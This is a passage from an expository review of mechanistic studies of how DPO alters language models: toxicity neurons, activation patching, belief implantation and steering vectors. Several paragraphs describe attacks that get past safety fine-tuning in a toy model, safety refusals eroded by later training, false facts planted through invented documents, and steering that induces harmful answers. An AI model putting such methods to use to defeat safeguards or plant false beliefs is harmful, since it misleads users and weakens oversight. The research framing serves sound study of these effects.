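Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this with activation patching in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. They ran DPO on GPT-2 Medium, Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using the 24,576 pairs and 1,199 test prompts from the earlier study. They averaged each neuron's activation in the DPO model over all the prompts and 20 generated tokens per prompt. They then fixed selected neurons in the original model at those averages and measured how far toxicity fell.

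Patching toxic neurons reproduced only a small part of DPO's effect, which is evidence against the view that DPO works mainly by suppressing them. Patching the 256 neurons most similar to a toxicity probe gave 23.9% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral, 3.1% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. A stricter selection, limited to neurons that visibly promote toxic words, contained between 3 and 59 neurons per model and accounted for 0.4% to 19.7% of the reduction. An earlier abstract, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, reported that removing the neurons' activations altogether accounted for 31.8%.

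The cut-off of 256 neurons is arbitrary, and it covers 0.26% of the neurons in GPT-2 Medium but only 0.06% in Llama, which could account for some of the difference between models. The original explanation still fails, because even in GPT-2, where the toxic neurons matter most, about three quarters of the reduction has to come from elsewhere.

Yang and colleagues also found that value vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.99 before and after DPO, which they describe as a minimal adjustment. But a cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of 8 degrees, or a perpendicular change of about 14% of the vector's length. By comparison, the average weight change of 0.17% that Lu and colleagues measured in OLMo models would give a cosine of about 0.999999. The value vectors therefore did not rotate far, but they could still have changed enough to matter.

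### Changes that mostly cancel

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron adds along the probe's direction before and after DPO. Depending on the model, between 52% and 58% of neurons moved away from toxicity, and the others moved towards it. On average, activations shifted by 0.66% in Llama and 16.71% in Mistral.

A neuron can reduce toxicity in two ways. If its value vector points towards toxicity, its activation has to fall, and if the vector points away, the activation has to rise. Yang and colleagues further divided the neurons by whether their activation was positive or negative before DPO, which gives four groups:

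| Value vector | Activation before DPO | Change that reduces toxicity | Share in GPT-2 Medium | Share in Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Falls | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Becomes more negative | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Rises | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Moves towards zero or above | 50.9% | 25.5% |

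The shares are percentages of the neurons that moved away from toxicity. Negative activations dominate in GPT-2 because its activation function leaves inactive neurons slightly below zero, and about 87% of its neurons have a negative average activation.

All four groups appear in every model, and each shifts according to its orientation. The paper presents this as a finding, but both results follow almost entirely from the definitions. Every neuron that reduces toxicity must belong to one of the groups, and if its value vector hardly changes, its activation must move in the direction shown. A more informative measure is the correlation, across all neurons, between the change in activation and the value vector's similarity to the probe. It was between 0.001 and 0.004, and in three of the four models it was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

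Yang and colleagues describe the shifts as "largely random". A tiny systematic tendency can still matter, because contributions in the same direction from hundreds of thousands of neurons add up, while random ones mostly cancel. The effect is also uneven across neurons. In every model except Llama, neurons with toxic value vectors and positive activations dominated the group with the largest reductions.

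### Patching the groups

The causal evidence comes from patching whole groups of neurons. The table gives average toxicity scores for the original models, DPO and the other interventions. These scores come from a different classifier than Lee and colleagues used, so they are not comparable with theirs.

| Intervention | GPT-2 Medium | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
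| None | 0.545 | 0.488 | 0.507 | 0.496 |
| Patch 256 toxic neurons | 0.465 | 0.482 | 0.455 | 0.488 |
| Subtract the probe | 0.310 | 0.260 | 0.350 | 0.335 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.245 | 0.191 | 0.241 |
| Patch all four groups | 0.139 | 0.260 | 0.138 | 0.278 |
| Edit activations using the probe | 0.203 | 0.216 | 0.125 | 0.241 |
| Edit activations using token embeddings | 0.238 | 0.216 | 0.162 | 0.258 |

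An appendix to the paper gives 0.221 instead of 0.191 for Mistral after DPO, which does not change the overall pattern.

Patching all four groups lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral. In Gemma and Llama, it achieved 94% and 85% of DPO's reduction. In Llama, patching the roughly 61,000 neurons with toxic value vectors and positive activations had no more effect than patching 256 of them. Adding the other three groups one at a time lowered the toxicity score from 0.488 to 0.465, 0.391 and 0.278. Reproducing DPO's effect therefore requires patching many neurons of different kinds, not just a few toxic ones.

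Fixing so many neurons at constant values might itself disturb the model, but the direction of the changes matters too. When the researchers patched the neurons that had moved towards toxicity, scores rose in all four models, to 0.536 in Llama and 0.853 in GPT-2.

But DPO makes both kinds of change at once, and the paper gives no result for patching both halves together. Patching only the helpful half shows that these changes can lower toxicity, but not that they account for DPO's effect. Patching activations also leaves out any direct contribution from changes to value vectors and attention weights.

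On Wikipedia text, DPO raised Llama's log perplexity from 1.94 to 2.69, which roughly doubled its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Patching the four groups reproduced most of the drop in toxicity but left log perplexity at 1.94, which suggests that DPO also changed things unrelated to toxicity.

Subtracting the probe from the final hidden state is the simplest alternative, since it adds the same vector everywhere. In Llama, it lowered toxicity from 0.496 to 0.335, which is 63% of DPO's reduction. The share ranged from 50% in Mistral to 94% in Gemma. Moving the hidden state along a single direction can thus produce at least half of DPO's reduction in toxicity, even if many neurons contribute to the movement along it. In Llama, however, the method also lowered the overlap between the model's continuations and the real Wikipedia text from 0.225 to 0.187, whereas DPO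 lowered it only to 0.221.

### Lowering toxicity without training

Yang and colleagues then tried to achieve the same result without DPO or any information from a DPO model. They lowered the activations of neurons that point towards toxicity by 1% and raised those of neurons that point away by 1%. When they did this to the 55% of neurons in each group most closely aligned with the probe, toxicity matched DPO's level in Llama and fell below it in the other three models.

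In Mistral, these 1% changes achieved more than DPO did with average shifts of nearly 17%. This would be expected if most of DPO's changes cancel out, because the edits all push in the same direction. However, the edited models had less overlap with the Wikipedia text (0.196 against 0.221 for DPO in Llama).

A second version replaced the probe with token embeddings. The researchers averaged the embeddings of five swear words and insults, subtracted the average for "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome", and used the resulting vector to decide which activations to raise and which to lower. With 60% of the neurons edited, toxicity was lower than after DPO in Gemma and Mistral, and slightly higher in GPT-2 and Llama.

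A difference between ordinary token embeddings from before preference training was enough to identify useful changes throughout the MLP layers. A model can therefore use a distinction already present in its embeddings to behave differently without changing them. In GPT-2 and Gemma, where the input and output embeddings share a table, the direction given by this difference also affects the logits of the swear words.

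The method treats toxicity as one direction, which is a considerable simplification. In GPT-2, Yang and colleagues separated toxicity into three directions, corresponding roughly to strong swearing, milder insults and sexual language. About 75% of value vectors pointed towards at least one of these directions and away from another, and about 74% of neurons reduced toxicity along one while increasing it along another. A neuron's group therefore depends on the kind of toxicity being measured.

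### Why the changes might spread out

Lee and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty spreads the changes across the network by discouraging large shifts in any one weight. But that penalty applies to output probabilities, not weights, and DPO enforces it only weakly in practice. Yang and colleagues added a separate KL term to their training, with a coefficient between 0.02 and 0.1 tuned for each model. Their results therefore describe DPO with an extra penalty, which may have affected how the changes were distributed.

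DPO's low learning rate could be a simpler explanation, since it doesn't depend on a KL term. Training the same model with and without the extra KL penalty would help separate the two explanations.

Evidence also suggests that the training signal is more concentrated than the final changes. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared the gradients of preferred and dispreferred responses in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. More than 90% of the entries in the difference between the two gradients were close to zero, compared with only 4% to 20% of the entries in SFT gradients. The paper attributes this to words that appear in both responses, whose contributions cancel out.

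Adam can still move weights whose gradients are near zero, so this is compatible with Altaf's finding that DPO changes almost every weight. If a minority of the weights carries most of the signal, many of the other changes could be incidental, which would fit the largely random shifts in activation.

### Small changes that affect only some inputs

A model that refuses to help build a bomb should still explain how to build a bicycle, so a small weight change has to affect some prompts and leave others alone. Training can do this by adding a term such as $p\,q^{\top}$ to a weight matrix, where $p$ and $q$ are vectors. For an input $x$, this term adds $p\,(q\cdot x)$ to the matrix's output. If $q$ is at right angles to the hidden states of safe prompts, the output for those prompts stays the same, while the output for unsafe prompts moves in the direction of $p$.

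*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana et al., 2024) found changes of this kind in a model with about 3 million parameters, trained on an artificial language. Each input combined operations with a string of symbols, and certain combinations counted as unsafe, much as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but not with "bomb". The researchers trained the model to carry out the operations in safe inputs and to answer unsafe inputs with a fixed null symbol. They compared SFT, DPO and unlearning, which explicitly trains against the unwanted answers.

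In the last two layers, the update to the MLP weights moved unsafe inputs in directions that the original weights hardly used, but had almost no effect on safe inputs. As a result, the two kinds of input formed separate clusters, which DPO separated further than SFT did. After DPO, the main direction held about 62% of the variance in the unsafe cluster, compared with 12% in the safe cluster.

The separation failed when an attack mixed symbols from safe and unsafe contexts, because these unsafe inputs produced activations similar to those of safe inputs and the update had little effect on them. The DPO model followed the instructions with 97.2% accuracy. Another attack, which combined a safe operation with an unsafe one, reached 31.5% with DPO, compared with 88.1% after SFT.

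All of the DPO results come from this small artificial model, which was trained with a modified DPO loss. Jain and colleagues weighted the preferred response by 0.1 and the dispreferred one by 0.01 or 0.002, whereas standard DPO uses the same $\beta$ for both. Training therefore relied much more on imitating the preferred response than standard DPO does.

The researchers also found separate clusters in the chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, but not in the pretrained versions. The chat versions differ by all of Meta's instruction and safety training, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of DPO. The study is best read as showing how a small update can change some hidden states differently from others. A vector added equally to every hidden state cannot do this at the layer where it is added.

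### Traits other than toxicity

Toxicity is unusually easy to study because the model has to avoid a recognizable set of words. Qualities such as helpfulness or accuracy may involve many different changes. The toxicity experiments were also limited to models with at most 8 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues expect to find similar neuron groups for other traits with two opposing sides, such as biased and unbiased text, but did not test this.

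Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-4B with DPO and five other methods on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general preferences. They compared the models before and after training using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few features chosen from thousands. They also used crosscoders, which do this for two models at once and give each feature a vector in both. Comparing the two vectors shows whether the feature has changed direction or disappeared.

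Most features of the original models survived all six methods. DPO tended to rotate the features that the two versions shared. In Llama and Qwen, it also made preferred and dispreferred responses harder for a linear probe to tell apart. This is surprising because DPO trains the model to favour one over the other. But a model can make a distinction in its output even when a linear probe cannot easily read it from a particular layer. Sinha and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that DPO degrades the model's understanding of preferences. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation and reasoning, DPO raised the average score slightly, from 6.33 to 6.45 in Llama and from 7.35 to 7.39 in Qwen.

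The experiment also cannot test whether DPO spreads its changes through the MLP weights, because the researchers froze those weights and trained only small additions to the attention matrices. They did not alter the features to see whether the model's behaviour would change. They also describe the autoencoders as having 4,096 features but analyse features numbered 6,910, 10,154 and 15,132, which is inconsistent. The finding that most features survive is plausible given how little the weights usually move, but the claims about particular features need replication.

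*The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) reverses the procedure by training an adapter on UltraFeedback that adjusts sparse-autoencoder features to steer the model towards preferred responses. This could show which features a preference dataset rewards across many traits. However, the paper uses SimPO, a related loss without a reference model, so the features it selects may not be the ones that DPO changes.

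## The view that DPO selects behaviour the model already had

If DPO leaves most of a model's features intact, the new behaviour may draw on abilities the model already had. On this view, pretraining gives the model knowledge and skills, SFT teaches it to respond like an assistant, and DPO changes how often it shows each behaviour it already has. Stable embeddings and small weight changes would then be unsurprising, because the model has little new information to store.

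The derivation of DPO partly supports this view, because the ideal policy only reweights texts that the reference model could already write. But the reference model gives every text some probability, so in this sense it could already write anything. The view is therefore informative only for behaviour that the reference model shows reasonably often. If DPO multiplies the odds of a behaviour by 148, as in the earlier worked pair, a behaviour that appeared in 1% of answers rises to 60%, while one that appeared in 0.01% rises to only 1.5%.

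DPO can also work with very little outside information. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts. A reward model ranked the answers, and the best and worst of each five formed a training pair. Ordinary DPO on these pairs raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 from 30.6% to 40.8%, although part of such a gain can come from longer answers. Since the model wrote all the answers itself, the only outside information was the prompts and the ranking. There are 20 ways to choose a best and a worst answer from five, so each choice supplied at most 4.3 bits, or about 32 kilobytes across all the prompts.

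### From LIMA to a measurable claim

The idea became prominent with *LIMA* (2023), in which Zhou and colleagues turned a pretrained model into a capable assistant with only 1,000 training examples. They proposed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training" and that alignment teaches it which format to use with people, a claim known as the superficial alignment hypothesis. Later that year, Lin and colleagues reported in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that a carefully designed prompt could make a pretrained model follow instructions without further training.

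*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the later dispute to undefined words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". Some critics took the hypothesis to mean that a few examples should be enough to reach a model's best performance, and showed that on many tasks they are not. Others found that retraining only the output layer did not produce good mathematical reasoning, and concluded that such reasoning is more than superficial.

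Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace the disputed words with a number, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. The program can use the model's weights, which don't count toward its length. It might contain a prompt, some training examples or the weights of a small adapter. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so every measured length is an upper bound.

On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. Adding a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the score of the largest, OLMo 3 32B, to 72.2%. Post-training made such programs almost unnecessary. The pretrained OLMo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score, while programs longer than 10,000 bits made little difference to the post-trained version.

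Better access to old skills may not fully explain these results. With the pretrained SmolLM3 3B, no method got above 58.4% on GSM8K, even with programs of about 6 gigabytes, but the post-trained version reached 82.8%. Either post-training added ability, or the methods tried on the pretrained model failed to bring out all the ability it already had. The post-training data also included GSM8K's own training problems, which could partly explain why the post-trained model needed so little further help. Because the comparison covers all of post-training, it does not show how much DPO contributed.

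The result about the output layer is directly relevant to embeddings. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared changing only this layer with other methods on OLMo 3 7B, it gave neither a short program nor high accuracy. They see no reason to limit the term "superficial" to such linear changes. A model may therefore need only a little information to use its mathematical skill, but changing the output table alone is a poor way to supply it.

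### Where the output probabilities change

If DPO selects among existing behaviours, its effects should be largest where the model could plausibly answer in more than one way. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) looked for such differences by training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with several values of $\beta$ and averaging each vocabulary token's change in log-probability over held-out responses. Probabilities generally fell, and a small group of tokens changed far more than the rest.

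Among tokens that occurred at least 100 times, the end-of-sequence token, which ends an answer, fell the most. It fell further at smaller values of $\beta$. At $\beta=0.01$, which gave the best benchmark score, the average answer became 75% longer. A model can write longer answers without gaining a new ability. If its chance of stopping after each sentence falls from 10% to 5%, the average answer grows from 10 sentences to 20.

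The same study shows that DPO can change behaviour without reversing the model's ranking of particular responses. Before DPO, the Mistral model gave the preferred response the higher probability in 43.5% of held-out pairs. After DPO with $\beta=0.1$, the share was 49.5%, yet the model's AlpacaEval 2 score had risen from 7.6 to 14.0. The implicit reward, which measures how much a response's probability has changed from the reference model, ranked 71.8% of the pairs correctly. At this common setting, DPO usually moved probabilities in the right direction but often not far enough to change their order.

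*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response, which usually determine whether the model refuses. Lu and colleagues counted refusals by searching the first 300 characters for phrases such as "I cannot", and a separate classifier gave the same result for 97% to 99% of responses.

The implicit reward of each token gives a more detailed but less reliable picture. *SparsePO* (Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) used DPO to train GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. In its example pair of reviews, words such as "pretty" and "weak" received high rewards, but so did isolated words with no obvious connection to sentiment. The paper's own method, which learns how much weight to give each token, ignored about 80% of tokens early in training, but in some runs as few as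 20% by the end. Even a preference about sentiment may therefore involve much more than a few emotional words.

The tokens with the largest implicit rewards also change during training. Zhao and colleagues found that the sets from early and late in a DPO run overlapped by 56%. If each set contains the top 20% of tokens, chance would give an overlap of 20%, so the early pattern persists only in part. The rewards also fluctuated most where the reference model was unsure of the next token, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between uncertainty and fluctuation size. A large reward can therefore reflect the reference model's uncertainty rather than a learned preference. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) adds that high-scoring tokens in a dispreferred response typically indicate poor text in which the policy has become too confident.

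Changes concentrated on a few tokens fit the selection view but do not prove it, because a newly learned skill can also depend on a few tokens, such as the digits in the answer to a sum.

### How earlier training affects the result

If DPO selects from behaviour the model learned earlier, two models that behave alike before DPO could still respond to it differently. Lu and colleagues tested this with six copies of OLMo-2-1B. Two were the web-text and safety-text copies described earlier, and the other four finished pretraining on one each of a second kind of web text, mathematics, synthetic educational text, and discussion of how AI models should behave. The safety text contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. All six copies went through the same SFT, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, and the same DPO, which used 60,000 pairs.

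After SFT, the copies scored within about one percentage point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability. The safety-text copy refused slightly less often than the web-text copy, but it kept more of its refusals during DPO. The same pattern appeared in three further comparisons. The table gives the fall in the refusal rate in percentage points, averaged over three sets of harmful requests.

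| Model and training after SFT | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B, DPO | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| OLMo-2-1B with both kinds of text, DPO | 35.9 | 20.9 |
| Pythia-1B, DPO | 25.3 | 10.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B, reinforcement learning on arithmetic | 16.9 | 6.1 |

In the second row, both copies trained on the same web text and safety text in opposite orders, so the order alone made a difference of 15 points. In the last row, both copies reached about 59% accuracy on the arithmetic task. The effect is therefore not specific to DPO. Stored refusal phrases do not explain the effect, because the text about how models should behave contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but gave no consistent protection.

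The advantage almost disappears when the final text is a tiny fraction of pretraining. With 500 million tokens added after the first 49 billion, the safety text preserved 9.1 points of refusals on the unfiltered prompts. When Lu and colleagues added the same amount after 4 trillion tokens, it preserved about 0.5 points. At that scale, the final text would have to contain about 40 billion tokens to make up 1% of pretraining, as it did in the main experiment.

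These results support the idea that the outcome of DPO depends on the model's state before training. They also make that idea harder to test, because the differences between the models did not show in their behaviour after SFT. A list of what a model can do before DPO is therefore not enough to predict what it will do afterwards. The experiment measured how much SFT-taught behaviour survived, so it provides little evidence about how DPO itself brings out behaviour.

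### Gains from poor starting points and weak answers

Large gains on tasks that the starting model did badly can be consistent with the selection view. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, for example, DPO roughly doubled how often Qwen2-7B gave the answer required by a supplied text, but a single steering vector increased it more. One vector is unlikely to have taught the model to understand text, so the low starting score probably reflected how the model used the supplied text, not an inability to understand it.

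Weak training data pose a more interesting challenge to this view. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if both are worse than its own. Geng and colleagues first removed responses by stronger models from a preference dataset and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. In a second experiment, they trained it on its own answers and those of the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

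| Further training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| SFT on the better answers from weaker models | 56.1 |
| DPO, better over worse answers from weaker models | 64.5 |
| SFT on its own answers | 62.7 |
| DPO, its own answers over those of the 3B model | 64.3 |
| DPO, answers of the 3B model over its own | 63.2 |

The gains from DPO were small, but training the model to imitate the same preferred answers made it worse, and reversing the pairs turned a gain into a loss. In a larger test, Geng and colleagues started from the SFT version of Tulu 3 8B. They paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and always preferred the larger model's answer. The resulting model matched the published Tulu model on a set of 11 benchmarks, even though the published recipe used much larger models to write answers and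 GPT-4o to choose between them.

The pairs probably indicated a direction, from less to more competent answers, in which the Tulu model could already go further than either Qwen model. The Qwen answers are unlikely to have supplied the missing ability themselves, since the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was no stronger than the Tulu model. Geng and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression, a much simpler model. They show that the difference between two teachers can point in the right direction and improve a student that is already better than both, even if both teachers give misleading labels.

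Their simplest experiment shows the effect such a direction can have. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 sections with bold headings per answer. SFT on answers with three sections reduced this to 4.4. Training the model with DPO to prefer answers with three sections over answers with two raised it to 81.1, and the model made almost every word a heading.

No training response looked like this, and the original model would practically never have written one. Suppose, for simplicity, that an answer has 100 places where a heading could go, and the model decides about each one independently. Raising the chance of a heading at every place from 5.9% to 81% multiplies the odds by 68, less than the change in the worked pair. But the original model's chance of writing at least 81 headings would have been about 1 in $10^{80}$.

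DPO thus does more than choose among complete responses that the model was already likely to write. It can shift many small choices in the same direction and produce text unlike anything the model wrote before. The selection view is still right about the small choices, such as writing a bold heading, because the model could already make each of them.

Whether the same applies to skills such as mathematics depends on what the starting model can do in repeated attempts. DPO could make correct solutions more frequent if the model already solves a problem occasionally, but better selection is a less convincing explanation if thousands of attempts contain no correct solution. Zhang and colleagues cite work that applies this kind of test to reinforcement learning, and a later study that also checked the intermediate steps and reported expanded reasoning abilities. Testing Tulu 3 this way before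 and after DPO would show whether its gains came from problems it could already sometimes solve.

### Behaviour and belief

Raina and colleagues go further than the selection view, arguing that DPO changes a model's output but not its beliefs. Testing this claim requires a definition of belief for a language model. Three measurable signs of belief are that the model applies an idea consistently across different wordings and tasks, that the idea persists through later training, and that results from internal probes match the model's output.

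In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested the first and third signs by implanting 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes should bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, to see whether it used the false temperature without a reminder. They also applied linear probes that they had trained to separate true statements from false ones. Separately, they checked whether the model abandoned a fact under challenge, by telling it that its training had included something false or having another model argue with it over four turns.

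The tests sometimes gave different results. When the researchers put a false fact in a persuasive prompt, the model used it in related tasks and the probes classed it as true, but the model often gave it up when challenged. After training on 40,000 invented documents that treated the fact as true, the model usually defended it, and in a second model, Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference. Facts that contradicted basic knowledge remained fragile. After training on an inverse-cube law of gravity, the model used the law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text.

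A stricter set of probes could still distinguish most implanted facts from true ones, though not the most plausible. Slocum and colleagues warn that the probes may have detected quirks of the invented documents rather than the model's disbelief in those facts.

These results weaken the argument that the shape of an update shows that a model's beliefs have not changed. Raina and colleagues describe LoRA as another form of vector addition that leaves beliefs untouched. But Slocum and colleagues used LoRA to train on the invented documents, and the implanted facts often passed their tests. A low-rank change to the weights can therefore alter what a model treats as true across many tasks.

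The study did not involve DPO or values, and its tests do not transfer directly because a preference label only marks one response as better and cannot be true or false as a statement about baking can. The nearest equivalent would be to check whether a model applies the same standard when it answers a question, judges someone else's answer and plans a task. Existing evidence on DPO covers only parts of this. DPO's effects do not always extend to paraphrased responses, which suggests that some learned preferences are tied to particular wordings.

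Internal probes give mixed results for preference training. In OLMo-2-32B, DPO made the model's choices follow more closely a direction for good versus bad that the model already had. If that direction counts as an evaluation, this is almost the opposite of acting without believing. But in two of their models, Sinha and colleagues found that preferred and dispreferred responses became less separable by a probe.

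The evidence on persistence mostly concerns behaviour that SFT taught. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, DPO reduced refusals without targeting them, and other researchers have shown that much of a model's safety training can be undone. The safety-text model kept more of its refusals than the web-text model but also refused more harmless requests, and classifier scores showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' answers were. The safety-text model had kept a general tendency to refuse but showed little sign of better judgement about harm.

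But a model may have believed something even if later training removes it. Llama 3.3 had learned the correct baking temperature in pretraining, and training on invented documents replaced it. For most of the implanted facts, the probes then classed the model's original, correct knowledge as false. If training can remove knowledge from pretraining, then when later training removes a refusal, that alone does not show whether the refusal reflected a belief or was only a behaviour.

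## Whether the change is one direction or many

DPO can move the hidden states of different prompts in nearly the same direction even when its weight updates span many directions, because the shift in a hidden state depends on the hidden state as well as on the weight update. Raina and colleagues report cosines of 0.92 to 0.96 between the shifts for different prompts and the mean shift. Mukherjee and colleagues found weight updates that span 99.8% of the independent directions available to them.

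### How a full-rank update can produce nearly parallel shifts

If training adds a change $\Delta W$ to a weight matrix, the matrix's output for a hidden state $h$ changes by $\Delta W\,h$. One update therefore produces a different shift for each hidden state, and similar hidden states get similar shifts.

Suppose hidden states have only two entries and the update is 0.01 times the identity matrix. This update has full rank and is equally strong in every direction. For two prompts with the hidden states $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$, the shifts are

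$$0.01\,(10,\ 1)=(0.1,\ 0.01),\qquad 0.01\,(10,\ -1)=(0.1,\ -0.01)$$

The mean shift is $(0.1, 0)$, and each shift has a cosine of 0.995 with it. The second singular value of the two shifts is a tenth of the first. By these measures the change looks almost rank-one, although the update has no preferred direction. The shifts point in nearly the same direction because the hidden states share a large first entry.

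We can write any hidden state as $h=\mu+d$, where $\mu$ is the average over all prompts and $d$ is the prompt's deviation from it. A weight update $\Delta W$ then produces the shift $\Delta W\mu+\Delta W d$, whose first term is the same for every prompt. If $\mu$ is much longer than the typical $d$, almost any update will move all prompts in roughly the same direction. Even a random update would do this, because a large random matrix approximately preserves angles. For example, if hidden states have a cosine of 0.94 to their mean, a random update would give them shifts with a cosine of about 0.94 to the mean shift.

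Real hidden states seem to have a large common part. *MetaSteer* compared 29,484 segments of generated text and found that their hidden states had similar positions whether the segments shared an instruction, a concept or a genre. Shuffling the segments made little difference. A high cosine between shifts therefore means little without a comparison to the cosine that a random update of the same size would produce in the same model.

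Conversely, a rank-one update $p\,q^{\top}$ shifts every hidden state $h$ along the single direction $p$, but the amount, $q\cdot h$, can vary between prompts. If it is +1 for half of the prompts and −1 for the other half, the mean shift is zero, and subtracting that mean would undo none of the update's effect. A rank-one update is therefore not equivalent to a steering vector, which adds the same amount for every prompt. Later layers can also turn parallel shifts into different directions or make different shifts more alike.

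### What a high cosine leaves out

Suppose each prompt's shift consists of a common part of length 3 and a prompt-specific part of length 1 at right angles to it. The cosine between each shift and the mean is $3/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.95, which is close to 1 even though a tenth of the shift's squared length is specific to the prompt.

The singular values can hide this part too. If the prompt-specific parts average out to zero and spread evenly over twelve directions, the second singular value relative to the first is

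$$\frac{1/\sqrt{12}}{3}\approx 0.096$$

This invented case would meet both criteria that Raina and colleagues report, a cosine between 0.92 and 0.96 and a second singular value below a tenth of the first. If their two figures describe the same shifts, without the mean removed, they imply a remainder of this kind. A cosine of 0.96 leaves 8% of the squared length outside the mean direction, and a cosine of 0.92 leaves 15%. For shifts of equal length, the remainder must spread over at least nine directions at a cosine of 0.96, and at least nineteen at 0.92, to keep every other singular value below a tenth of the first.

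The prompt-specific part of the shift can strongly affect the answer even if it makes up only a tenth of the squared length. In the earlier example, where the right answer is "Closed" for Sunday and "Open" for Monday, suppose the unembedding vectors of the two words are 1 apart. A prompt-specific shift of length 1 towards "Closed" on Sunday multiplies the odds of "Closed" over "Open" by 2.7, and the opposite shift on Monday does the same for "Open". The common part, though three times as long, has no effect on this choice if it is at right angles to the line between the two vectors.

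Three controls would make the measurements more informative. The first is to centre the data by subtracting the mean shift before computing singular values. Without centring, the largest singular value mostly reflects the mean shift, so it adds little to the cosine. In the invented case, centring would leave twelve equally strong directions. If a single direction still dominated after centring, that would be much better evidence that DPO adjusts one thing by varying amounts.

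An SFT baseline, which the experiment by Raina and colleagues lacks, would also show how much of the common shift comes from learning a style of response. The most direct control is to remove the component along the main direction from the DPO model's hidden states and see which changes in behaviour remain. The test questions should include some where the preferred answer depends on the prompt, as with the bank's opening hours, because a general score for politeness or helpfulness could return to its original level even if the model kept all the prompt-specific behaviour it had learned.

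### Replacing a weight update with a vector

Several researchers have tried to turn weight changes into changes in hidden states, which tests more directly how much a single vector can replace. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares the two for the feed-forward network in each layer. For small changes, altering the network's input has the same mathematical form as altering its weights, except for one term, $(\Delta W_d)\,m$, where $W_d$ is the network's output matrix and $m$ holds the neurons' activations. Adding a shift after the network can supply this term.

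Adila and colleagues then trained such shifts at the end of each layer. Average accuracy came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning, with only 0.04% as many trained parameters. The result shows that a small number of parameters can replace a large weight update when the shift can vary with the input. It is not strong support for the steering view, because the shifts are functions of the hidden state, not fixed vectors. The comparison was also with SFT, not DPO. *Why Steering Works*, by Xu, Wu and colleagues, describes fine-tuning and steering within one framework, as weight updates that a control signal can vary, but this does not make a fixed vector equivalent to a trained model.

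Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, did convert weight updates into fixed vectors. They started with LoRA adapters that each produce one behaviour, and let $s$ be the strength of an adapter, from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). For a prompt $x$, the hidden state with the adapter is approximately

$$h'(x,s)\approx h(x)+s\,\frac{\partial h'}{\partial s}(x,0)$$

The derivative gives the direction in which the hidden state starts to move when the adapter is turned on. This direction depends on the prompt, so Kunda and colleagues average it over many prompts to get one steering vector.

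This introduces two errors, because the hidden state may not keep moving in a straight line as $s$ grows, and the average may fit individual prompts poorly. Kunda and colleagues prove that the averaging error is small if the prompts have similar hidden states or if the shift changes little from one hidden state to another. Replacing both shifts with their mean loses 1% of their squared length in the example with the identity matrix and 10% in the example with parts of length 3 and 1.

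The resulting vectors controlled behaviour more accurately than existing steering methods, and more accurately still when Kunda and colleagues combined the adapters in a way that penalized variation between prompts. This suggests that ordinary weight updates contain prompt-specific changes that a fixed vector misses, and that training can reduce these changes if designed to, though the DPO loss has no term for this.

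In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) used SFT to train Qwen3.5-27B on examples of insecure code, which can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They averaged the change in hidden states over 6,000 coding requests and added this average, tripled in the main experiments, to the original model's hidden states. The steered model gave harmful answers even more often than the fine-tuned one, but those answers contained less unrequested code. The average kept the broad change in behaviour but lost some of the content of the training data. Because the average was tripled, the higher rate of harmful answers does not show that the unscaled average has as strong an effect as the training.

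### Why a vector that works is weak evidence

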